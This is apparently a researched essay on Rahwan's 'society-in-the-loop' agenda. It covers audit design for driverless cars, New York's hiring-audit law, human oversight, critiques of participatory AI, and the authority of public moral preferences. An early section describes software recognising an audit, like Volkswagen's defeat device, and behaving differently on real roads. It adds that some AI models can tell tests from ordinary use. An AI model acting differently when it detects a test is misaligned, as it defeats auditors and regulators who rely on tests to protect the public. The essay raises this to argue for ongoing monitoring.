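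The verdict also depends on which journeys the auditor chooses. If she simulated a quarter as much night driving, cyclists would suffer 60 of 250 injuries, or 24%, and the same car would pass. The agreement therefore has to specify the mix of journeys as well as the limit. It also needs a cap on total injuries, because a car that injured 600 passengers and 200 cyclists over the same journeys would meet the 25% limit while being more dangerous to everyone.

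### When a system can recognise the test

Rahwan warns that a car could pass such an audit and then drive differently on the street. He compares this to a "defeat device", a feature that interferes with a car's emissions controls on the road but not during the official test. In the famous case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, the software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and American researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Driving software might recognise an audit from a different clue, such as an unusually high proportion of ethical dilemmas. Researchers have since found that some AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use.

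Rahwan concludes that auditors must keep monitoring systems in real use. This matters even when nobody is deliberately breaking the agreement. In Amsterdam, for example, bias reappeared during the pilot of Smart Check.

A monitor can learn more from the distances a car keeps than from injuries, which are too rare to be much use. If the software left cyclists 1.5 metres in simulation but 1.1 metres on real streets, a regulator would have reason to investigate long before the injury figures showed a problem. She would need data from the manufacturer's cars or from her own cameras, and Rahwan does not say who would give her the power to demand the manufacturer's data.

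### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial algorithms for bias. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers to choose whom to hire or promote, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main statistic is the impact ratio:

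impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a program advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 may publish it and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result.

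Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same program while only one has to audit it, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it. Of the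 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably showed better results than the unpublished ones.

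### What the published audits could show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024. It found more bad results than the earlier one and also gave less reason to trust the good results. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine ratios in 386, because one audit contains many ratios and the larger collection covers another year.

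The auditors often did not know the race or sex of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In the example of 100 women of whom the program advanced 40, there could also be 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the program rejected, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women it advanced, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. A published ratio of 0.8 is therefore not very informative by itself. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this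 assumption is extreme. When they spread the unidentified applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits did not measure the tool in use. The law allows test data if an employer has too few real records, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers could also rely on real records pooled from other companies, which might have used the tool differently. People reading an audit on an employer's website could rarely tell how much of the data came from that employer.

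The city did little to correct any of this. Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants can rarely tell that a program has assessed them, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, and the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

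New York has since moved closer to continuous monitoring in another field. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash settled a case over workers' pay for $131.5 million. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), workers will be able to send details of their trips directly to the city's new team of data scientists, technologists and economists. This will give the agency evidence beyond the company's own reports, from the people who lose money if the company breaks the rules. Job applicants have less evidence to send, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection.

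### Whose standard the auditors applied

The public had some part in New York's law. Elected council members passed it, and the department held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. But a study of those comments, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools the law covers. Lobbying also helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age.

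Nobody asked New Yorkers how large a difference between groups they would accept, either. The 0.8 threshold that people compare the results with comes from federal guidelines. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules therefore require measurement without an agreed standard for judging the results. State law has partly filled this gap since December 2025 by expressly allowing claims against employers whose practices have a discriminatory effect, even without intent, unless the practice is necessary for the business and no less discriminatory one would do. But a judge who hears such a claim will decide what is acceptable only after the harm has happened.

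Legislators elsewhere have given inspectors more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois adopted audit provisions in 2026 in a law called SB 315. Both measures are too new to judge by their results.

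Europe's elected institutions wrote the duties in the AI Act, but the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Under that code, developers of the most powerful models set their own criteria for which serious risks are acceptable and must justify them. An inspector can find that a company has broken its own rules or justified them poorly. These checks are useful, but the public did not set the limits being checked.

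### Whether a human supervisor helps

Rahwan's formula adds a social contract to human supervision, so it depends on supervisors being able to supervise. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of them and argued in 2022 that people are unable to do the job these policies give them. They often defer to a wrong recommendation or override a right one. He thought the policies could also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm beforehand, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public to review and approve that case. This is close to society-in-the-loop, but it doesn't assume that human oversight already works.

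Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives two reasons why human supervisors fail. The first is scale, since a company with enough reviewers to make every decision properly would not need the software. The second is that supervisors have little power. A social network's moderators see only the posts that the software passes to them, and they apply the company's rules under pressure to work quickly. They take on responsibility for decisions that executives and engineers have mostly shaped. The argument about power is stronger. Scale is less of an obstacle than Clyde suggests, because reviewers can find a pattern of mistakes by checking a sample or only the doubtful cases.

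Lawmakers still rely on human supervisors, and the AI Act and other rules require human oversight for high-risk uses. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) introduces case studies from social care, aviation and driver monitoring, which found this oversight hard to define and not well implemented. How well it works depends largely on whether the supervisor has the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine.

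The public seems to find a human supervisor reassuring. In an experiment published in 2022, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate short descriptions of public decisions that differed in importance, in who oversaw them and in how often they went wrong. Adding a human to the loop made decisions by algorithm seem more legitimate, even when serious errors were likely. The effect was largest for the most consequential decisions, such as parole, policing and healthcare. An agency could therefore win acceptance for a bad system by adding an official who rarely changes anything. Most people Keswani's team interviewed about kidneys wanted substantial human oversight, and a token supervisor would appear to provide it.

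In New York, human supervision can even remove the public's check on a hiring system. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips explains that companies fall outside the audit law if they make sure human managers play the predominant role in hiring decisions. The exemption relies on managers to catch what an auditor would have caught, but a manager sees one application at a time, and an impact ratio only appears over hundreds of them.

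## Whether the proposal is too vague or unworkable

Some critics doubt that society can make a contract about algorithms at all, or think that trying would do more harm than good, and better audits would not satisfy them. Few of them discuss Rahwan's article itself. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) comes closest, listing the article among the works of a "participatory turn" in AI design, a movement to involve the people a system affects in designing it. Most of the others object to that movement or to efforts to make algorithms fairer, and their objections apply to society-in-the-loop only where it shares the same assumptions.

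### Who belongs to society

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, which political theorists call the boundary problem. States mostly inherit an answer from their existing borders and citizenship, but an algorithm has no established group of citizens.

A common suggestion is to include everyone whom a decision affects. Maas and Moreno Inglés take this view when they write of stakeholders instead of citizens, since AI systems operate across borders. They expect the task to get harder as a system's reach grows, from a medical program to one in public administration to ChatGPT. If a chatbot's users in every country elected a council to write its rules, one vote per person would give India more than 2,000 times as many votes as Malta, while one vote per country would give a Maltese voter more than 2,000 times the weight of an Indian one. The chatbot would also affect people who never use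 it, such as an illustrator who loses work to it. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that strictly including everyone affected would let nearly everyone vote on nearly everything.

People who are not yet born can't vote on a program that plans flood defences, though it will affect them. Hypothetical agreement can include them, because Rawls's veil of ignorance also hides which generation one belongs to. Another option is a trustee, such as the commissioner for future generations in Wales, who reviews public bodies' decisions and recommends changes. In both cases, somebody alive today has to guess what later generations would want. An agreement that expires every few years would at least let later generations revise it, but they could not undo harm already done.

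The best reply is that democracies haven't solved the boundary problem either, and they still make laws that most people accept. A rough boundary may be good enough if people outside it can challenge their exclusion. Many systems also have fairly obvious main groups, such as the transplant candidates and donors affected by a kidney ranking. The objection is therefore much stronger against a contract for a global chatbot than against one for a local public service.

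### Nobody to enforce the contract

In Hobbes's theory, a sovereign punishes whoever breaks a contract. Rahwan describes algorithms as sovereigns over parts of people's lives, so his contract has to bind the most powerful party, which is often a company that has not agreed to it. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) presents the contract as a way to hold a system and its developers accountable, but this works only if someone can make the developers comply.

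Maas and Moreno Inglés describe the problem as domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A company can consult people this year and stop next year. Participants can't make it use their suggestions, and people it didn't invite can't make it invite them. Even if the company behaves well, its subjects, like people under a benevolent dictator, have no guarantee that it will continue to. The comparison, like Hume's to a man on a ship, is fairest for people who can't easily leave, such as patients who depend on software their hospital chose.

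A company may also avoid an agreement that it would like the whole industry to follow. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite an argument by LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni that voluntary ethics guidelines create a social dilemma of this kind. Suppose there are four companies, and following an agreement with the public costs a company £3 million. Each company that follows it raises public trust in the industry, which is worth £1 million to each of the four.

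| Companies that follow the agreement | Result for each follower | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +£1 million | – |
| Three | £0 | +£3 million |
| One | −£2 million | +£1 million |
| None | – | £0 |

All four companies do better if everyone follows the agreement than if nobody does, but each gains £2 million by dropping out, whatever the others do. A fine above £2 million would remove that incentive if the company were certain to pay it. If the regulator caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed £20 million. New York's hiring law had neither large fines nor much enforcement.

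Rahwan argues that society-in-the-loop requires government regulation and industry standards, with oversight. The rules would then not depend on companies signing them, just as a pollution law does not depend on a factory owner's signature. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest what such a law could contain. It would not fix the number or type of stakeholders, because even hospitals in the same country work differently. It would require developers to work with an independent person trained in involving stakeholders, who would advise on whom to invite and check what happened to their input. Developers would publish the input and show how they had used it, and participants could contest the result. The AI Act is weaker. One of its recitals says only that providers should involve external stakeholders "when relevant". A regulator should probably appoint the independent person, given what happened when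 New York's employers chose their own auditors.

If the state enforces the terms, however, the algorithmic social contract looks much like ordinary regulation with better public input. Rahwan accepts the resemblance but still sees value in a framework that covers the whole loop, especially as better data shorten the time between finding a problem and adjusting the policy.

### Participation as cover

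A company may also consult people to make a decision look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues (2022), whom Maas and Moreno Inglés quote, call this "participation-washing" and object to exploitative forms of community involvement in machine learning. Birhane and colleagues (2022) warn that participation can legitimise unfair power structures, as when colonial rulers co-opted local systems of authority. Both papers are about participatory AI in general, but the criticism applies to Rahwan's proposal because he suggests several ways to collect people's values and no penalty for ignoring them.

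Maas and Moreno Inglés judge participation by a ladder that the American planner Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. At the bottom, officials educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. In the middle, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials ask for opinions that carry little weight. At the top, citizens share or control the decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés hold that participation empowers people only at the top, and that people must be able to refuse a system altogether, an option designers rarely offer. By this standard, the Moral Machine is on a middle rung at best, however many people answer it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could only advise, was also on a middle rung. The islanders whom Esvelt gave a veto over his mice were near the top.

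Defenders can reply that a company that consults people and ignores them has no more power than one that consults nobody. This is true, but a sham consultation can still do harm, because the company can cite it when people object later. Organisers can make a sham easier to detect by publishing in advance which choices are open, including whether to build the system, and reporting afterwards what changed. A company that planned to change nothing would then have to say so at the start or publicly break its word.

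### Costly and perhaps redundant

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation overlaps with existing governance and uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. He also expects it to overlook moral problems and create new ones, and he considers it the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand.

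He also argues that the demand rests on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct this argument, participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. It could be justified if a system exercised coercive power, had pervasive effects on people's lives, or drew them into a scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI does any of these things by itself. A court that uses a risk score is coercive, for example, but it was coercive before it adopted the score, and the law already governs what judges may do.

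Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer function in a modern society without being subject to AI systems, and that this is a broader kind of coercion. They add that nobody can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because designers build values into it, for instance when they define fairness. The second reply is more convincing. People can't avoid the electricity grid either, but hardly anyone wants a citizens' panel to design its transformers. A definition of fairness is different because it determines who suffers from a system's mistakes.

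The objection that the proposal is redundant is harder to dismiss. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* associates Himmelreich with the view that existing municipal, national or supranational political institutions should govern AI. These institutions can enforce their decisions, and voters can replace the people who run them. But they don't always use their powers, and they sometimes learn of a system too late to use them, as Amsterdam's elected council found with Smart Check. A news filter can also influence the elections that decide who regulates it.

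The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic, and says the question is more how to democratise AI than whether to. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part, and Rahwan never proposed a public vote on technical details. All of them could probably support a law requiring a city to consult a representative panel before buying a system like Smart Check. *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* identifies eight sceptical arguments that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, though it accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks.

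### The power around the algorithm

A fair algorithm can still serve an unfair arrangement. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) criticises "algorithmic reformism", which means making algorithms fairer and more transparent without changing the problem they are meant to solve. Balch uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between state power, economic power and social power, which comes from people's ability to organise voluntarily. He argues that economic power dominates because large technology companies own the hardware and fund much of the research.

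Balch's example is a food bank whose researchers want an algorithm that gives the most food to the most people. Their first version gives everyone the smallest possible amount except the last visitor, who gets all the rest. They then change it to share the food fairly, explain each amount and let people dispute it. Balch thinks they should next involve the food bank's patrons and ask whether the algorithm reduces undernutrition better than other ways of distributing food. He also thinks they should look at what it can't change, such as how donors fund food banks and why some people can't afford healthy food.

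Rahwan's contract could cover such questions, since it concerns who gains and who loses. But his tools apply once somebody has already decided to build a system. The Pittsburgh charity's stakeholders, for instance, weighed poverty against driving distance within an algorithm, but they did not compare the algorithm with other ways of feeding people.

Balch's own proposals are less definite than the reforms he criticises. He suggests that researchers follow social theorists when an injustice is very persistent, but voters did not choose the theorists either. He also accepts that reforming algorithms is important and works better when combined with deeper changes. Someone who gets a fair share of food today benefits even if the causes of her poverty remain.

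Maas and Moreno Inglés extend the argument to the ownership of AI. They cite a report that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. They recommend exploring other forms of ownership, including cooperatives owned by their workers or users. They discuss public ownership of digital services at the most local level practical, and also cooperatives run on blockchains, which again raises Scott's warning about contracts that nobody can leave. They describe these ideas as preliminary and offer no evidence that such owners could build a large AI model.

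### Filling in the agenda

Rahwan can answer part of the charge of vagueness by pointing out that he called society-in-the-loop an agenda, described his list of tools as incomplete, and wrote that the ideas were "not entirely new". That defence was reasonable in 2017, but an agenda should eventually lead to instructions that a designer can follow.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such instructions with a framework called collective control, which divides the development of an AI system into stages and matches most of them to a known type of voting problem. Besides training a model on people's values, the framework covers who takes part at which stage, which choices they can influence, and how their input affects the result.

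Suppose that a public hospital wants a program to rank patients for intensive care when its beds are full. Applied to this case, the stages raise questions like these:

| Stage | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should a program rank patients at all, and on what conditions? | Yes or no, or a list of measures with limits |
| Data | May it learn from records made during a pandemic? | A share for each type of data, or a ban |
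| Labelling | Which past patients benefited from intensive care? | One verdict per patient, or the spread of opinions |
| Type of model | May it be too complex to explain? | One design, or a list of unacceptable ones |
| Training goal | Should it aim at survival or at years of life gained? | One goal or a balance |
| Deployment | Has the finished program met the conditions? | A final decision |
| Daily use | Which principle prevails if two of them conflict? | Principles fixed in advance, since nobody can vote at 3 a.m. |

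To set the limits on a measure, Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median, which Conitzer and colleagues had proposed for gasoline and landfill. For example, nine panel members might each say how many percentage points the admission rate for disabled patients may fall below the rate for others with the same medical need. If they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, the median is 2, and the hospital has a definite instruction not to switch the program on if the gap exceeds two points.

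Choosing the measures is harder. Suppose the hospital can track three, and 66 of 100 panel members approve of survival, length of stay and speed. The other 34 approve of equal access for disabled patients and equal access for older patients. A simple count selects the majority's three. A common proportional rule halves the weight of a member's vote once one of her measures has won. Survival wins the first round with 66 votes. The majority's other measures then have 33 votes each, so access for disabled patients wins the second round with 34. Length of stay wins the third with 33, against 17 for access for older patients. Both procedures solve the same type of voting problem, and the framework doesn't specify which to use. Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing measures and limits together.

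They also propose tests of the finished system. One of them, called participation, requires that nobody loses by giving her views:

result with i's input ⪰ᵢ result without i's input

A disability association might tell a hospital's program about equipment that its members use, hoping for better care, and the program might treat the equipment as a sign that they will do badly. The hospital could replay 1,000 past nights with and without the association's input and count how often its members ended up worse off in the association's view. Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting failures this way because no complex system will pass every time. They are more doubtful about anonymity, the rule that everyone's input should count equally, because a program that ignored everybody would satisfy it.

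The framework does not say who should be on the hospital's panel. Bachmann and colleagues include everyone affected, represented by advocacy groups or regulators where the questions are too technical. They leave it to further democratic decisions, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, to set how much weight each group gets, though somebody would have to choose that council. Their model excludes the system's developer from the stakeholders because the developer has the final say over what the system does. They leave out monitoring after launch because they consider it a matter for wider governance.

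For a public hospital, the health authority could fill these gaps by naming the groups, making the panel's limits a condition of buying the program, and checking the admission figures every month. A company with a global chatbot could work through the same table, but no authority could name the groups for all its users or enforce the result everywhere.

Himmelreich's point about the resources participation takes also applies to the hospital. Holding a separate two-day panel of 40 people for each of the seven questions would take 560 person-days, while a single five-day panel of the same size would take 200. Bachmann and colleagues want a separate authorisation for each new use, so the hospital would have to consult people again before using the program to allocate ordinary beds. The hospital could reasonably spend most of the panel's time on the conditions and the training goal, and leave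 the more technical choices to engineers, who would have to explain the consequences.

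## How far public opinion should bind designers and regulators

A hospital that lets a panel set the conditions for its program gives up some of its own authority. A ministry that commissions a survey gives up none, because it can read the results and do as it likes. Public views can carry at least five degrees of authority. Suppose that a representative survey finds that 70% of a country's adults want driverless cars to protect children before elderly people when a car cannot protect both. What the regulator must do next depends on the degree:

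| Degree | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|
| Information | Know the result, then decide as she thinks best |
| Tie-breaker | Adopt the rule if her expert advisers cannot agree |
| Follow or explain | Adopt the rule, or publish her reasons for rejecting it |
| Limit | Avoid anything the public finds unacceptable, and choose freely among the rest |
| Final word | Adopt the rule |

### The proponents in 2017 and 2020

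Rahwan quotes Lippmann's claim that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Lippmann attributed this to lack of expertise rather than stupidity, since even a medical expert is an amateur on interest rates. He wanted the public to check the use of state power, with help from experts and journalists who argue with one another in terms outsiders can follow.

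Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this but adds that the public also shapes moral values. Experts can influence those values with facts, for instance about exercise and health, but they "alone cannot dictate what societal values should be". He writes that the public's values must influence the measures by which people judge experts and algorithms. He also describes citizens as the arbiters of government, who stay out of the details but can replace the people in charge. This gives them the final say on who governs and something like a limit on the aims officials may pursue, though "influence" is vague and could mean much less.

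Three years later, Awad and colleagues, including Rahwan, answered the objection that citizens are too naive to consult. They agreed that policy experts, not a referendum, should regulate ethical tradeoffs. But they argued that experts should know what citizens prefer, whether or not they follow those preferences, and may use them to break a tie. Experts who depart from public preferences must be prepared for friction and think carefully about how to justify their choice in public. This is weaker than a duty to follow or explain, because experts would explain their choice to avoid trouble, and nobody could demand an explanation.

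The two texts agree that lay people should not vote on regulations and that experts need to know the public's values. They differ on who should resolve tradeoffs between those values. In 2017 Rahwan wrote that society must do so and agree on who bears the burdens, while in 2020 he and his colleagues left these decisions to experts. One could reconcile the two positions by treating the experts as society's representatives, since voters can replace the governments that appoint them. The 2020 article does not make that argument, though it still calls the process society-in-the-loop. The later position gives the public less power, and objections to rule by opinion poll do not apply to it.

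Members of the team defended the modest version again in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They argue mainly that experts who want to serve the public interest have to find out what it is, but they think public opinion should not be the final word.

### When the experts are split

The team's example of a tie is a rule from the German ethics commission of 2017. The rule bans distinctions by age and other personal features and prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The team reads the last two statements as contradictory opinions that the experts pushed into one recommendation, and suggests that citizens' preferences could decide between them.

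The conflict may be smaller than that. A general program that reduces injuries can lower everyone's risk, because nobody knows in advance who will be in the road. Choosing at the moment of the crash to kill one particular person to save two others is a different act, and a commission could consistently allow the first and forbid the second. If so, there was no tie to break. The example shows a weakness of the tie-breaker, because somebody has to declare the experts divided. On a hard moral question an official can nearly always find one dissenting expert, so she could use the tie-breaker whenever she expected to like the public's answer.

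Bonnefon, a member of the team, nevertheless had a fair complaint about the German process. He sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists but regrets that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed (quoted in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*).

### Harris and the human-rights objection

The philosopher John Harris would give such surveys no authority. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) attributes to the Moral Machine's creators a four-step argument that he thinks fails at every step. By his account, they find out what the public prefers, then claim popular acceptance for it and present it to owners and manufacturers as the best solution. They treat citizens' agreement as a moral licence, and take that licence as permission to program cars to kill people outside to save those inside.

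Two English cases show what Harris thinks a survey leaves out. In 1884 a court found two shipwrecked sailors guilty of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they had done it to save their own lives and a third man's. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker one would die, but only after a careful legal process and for that case alone. Harris concludes that a mature democracy cannot settle such matters by collecting quick answers to something like a computer game. He thinks public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, and that asking people what they prefer is no better a guide to ethics than to the shape of the earth.

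Paulo and colleagues reply that parliaments can change the law within constitutional limits and may consider voters' preferences when they do. They find it circular to condemn a preference because it conflicts with the law, since one could equally condemn the law because it conflicts with the preference. The sailors were also acting in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule for crashes that will happen repeatedly. If the regulator refuses to write one, a car may let two groups die when it could have saved one of them.

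They also doubt that moral philosophers have better intuitions than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced the effect of a question's order or wording on moral judgements. This is a good reason not to defer to philosophers' immediate reactions, but a weaker reason to ignore an expert commission, whose members have months to examine evidence and must justify their conclusions.

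Harris is right that a majority cannot, through its answers, give permission on behalf of a pedestrian who never agreed. Dworkin denied that hypothetical contracts bind anyone for much the same reason. But Awad and colleagues did not ask for that permission in 2020, and Harris goes too far in calling their data useless. A regulator who intends to overrule the public can use such data to prepare, because it helps her estimate how many people she has to persuade.

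A human-rights objection identifies more precisely which public preferences designers and regulators may not follow. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's life and forbids discrimination in securing that right. On this argument, if cars always spared the young in one country and the old in another, they would violate the right to life of the old in the first and the young in the second, however many people approved. Survey results might not protect the manufacturer in a negligence case either. The UK Supreme Court has said that a court decides for itself what a reasonable person would do, and that evidence from members of the public about how they would behave is irrelevant.

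This objection excludes certain rules whether voters, commissions or parliaments propose them, so it gives no reason to prefer experts to the public. It also leaves open tradeoffs that do not sort people by personal features, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist. Those who raised the objection knew of no court that had ruled on a car programmed in this way.

### Screening a preference before using it

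Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, reject both Harris's position and the opposite one, that cars should simply follow the strongest preferences. They argue that the strongest preferences differ between regions, and that some, such as a wish to save one's own ethnic group, should not count however strong they are. But ethical theories conflict, and they rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, so ignoring everyone else's intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

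Their alternative adapts reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. The judgements in their version are the public's, and the aim is a policy instead of a complete moral theory. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Screening the data.** Researchers exclude answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of questions. They check that the sample represents the population and, where they can, that people behave as they say they would.
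2. **Testing against theories.** Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and lay people examine which serious ethical theories support each preference. They dismiss a preference that most of the theories reject, even if it is popular.
3. **Making policy.** A fairly small group writes the policy, taking account of the surveys and of any earlier citizens' juries, and submits it to the ordinary democratic process.

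Savulescu and colleagues apply three moral theories to the Moral Machine's results. On the Kantian view, it is wrong to trade one person's rights for another's benefit. Utilitarianism favours the choice that maximises total well-being, and contractualism favours the one people would make without knowing who they would be in the crash.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
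|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Dismissed |

The preference for saving the young is the hardest of these cases. It passes their screening because the respondents' own age, sex and education did not reverse it, and because health services already give some priority to younger patients. But Paulo and colleagues point out that when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment in wording that mentioned killing, only 38.8% chose to save the young and 61.1% chose equality. A preference that loses its majority when people are given another option is too unstable to base a law on.

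The theories then give different answers. A utilitarian favours the young because they have more well-being ahead of them, while the German commission took the Kantian side. For contractualism, Savulescu and colleagues draw on a study in which participants chose which of two infants to save. Participants usually saved the one who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss if one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might therefore save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. But the infants had all lived equally long, so the study cannot show whether people think an old person has already had her fair share of life.

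Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some ethical theories support and others reject. On their view, the public has no authority where the theories agree against it, but its preferences work much like a tie-breaker where reasonable theories conflict. The people who choose the theories therefore have a lot of power. For example, if the deliberators added human-rights law to the table as a fourth column, the columns would be evenly divided on age.

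### The power to refuse

Anyone who dislikes the rules built into a driverless car can decline to buy one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, call this the ethical opt-out and think ignoring it would be a grave mistake. People can also refuse to register as organ donors, or, in American states that elect judges, vote for candidates who promise not to use sentencing algorithms. Even a perfect ethical rule does no good if enough people refuse the system that uses it.

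In an earlier survey by the same three researchers, participants approved of cars that might sacrifice them but preferred to own one that would not. Savulescu and colleagues report that participants rated their willingness to buy the first kind at 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for the second. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and that deaths fall in proportion to the number of driverless cars. Suppose also that cars that always minimise deaths would prevent 80 of those deaths if everyone bought them, and that cars that slightly favour their passengers would prevent 70. If 30% of drivers bought the cars that minimise deaths, 24 deaths would be prevented, compared with 42 if 60% bought the cars that favour passengers.

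Bonnefon and colleagues conclude from this argument only that officials need to know people's preferences, whether they adapt the rules to those preferences or try to persuade people to change them. They take no side on which of these officials should do. The ethical opt-out therefore supports giving public opinion only the lowest degree of authority, which is to inform officials.

People's refusal to use a system would be a poor basis for anything beyond a minimum standard, because it counts only those who can refuse. Pedestrians encounter driverless cars whether or not they like the programming, and defendants cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. People may also refuse a system on incomplete information. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had wrongly flagged 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend,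 compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Bonnefon and colleagues expect that far more people have heard about this disparity than know that equalising the error rates would usually make the same score correspond to different risks for the two groups.

Governments can also make it harder to opt out. Savulescu and colleagues would use incentives, or even coercion, to get people into more ethical cars. This could backfire, because participants in the earlier survey said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives.

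### A gap that a vote might fill

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the public is owed more than a hearing. Reasonable people disagree about values, whether any are objectively correct, and how to find out. Designers therefore can't justify building particular values into a system by showing that those values are correct. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill this gap in the justification by giving everyone affected a say.

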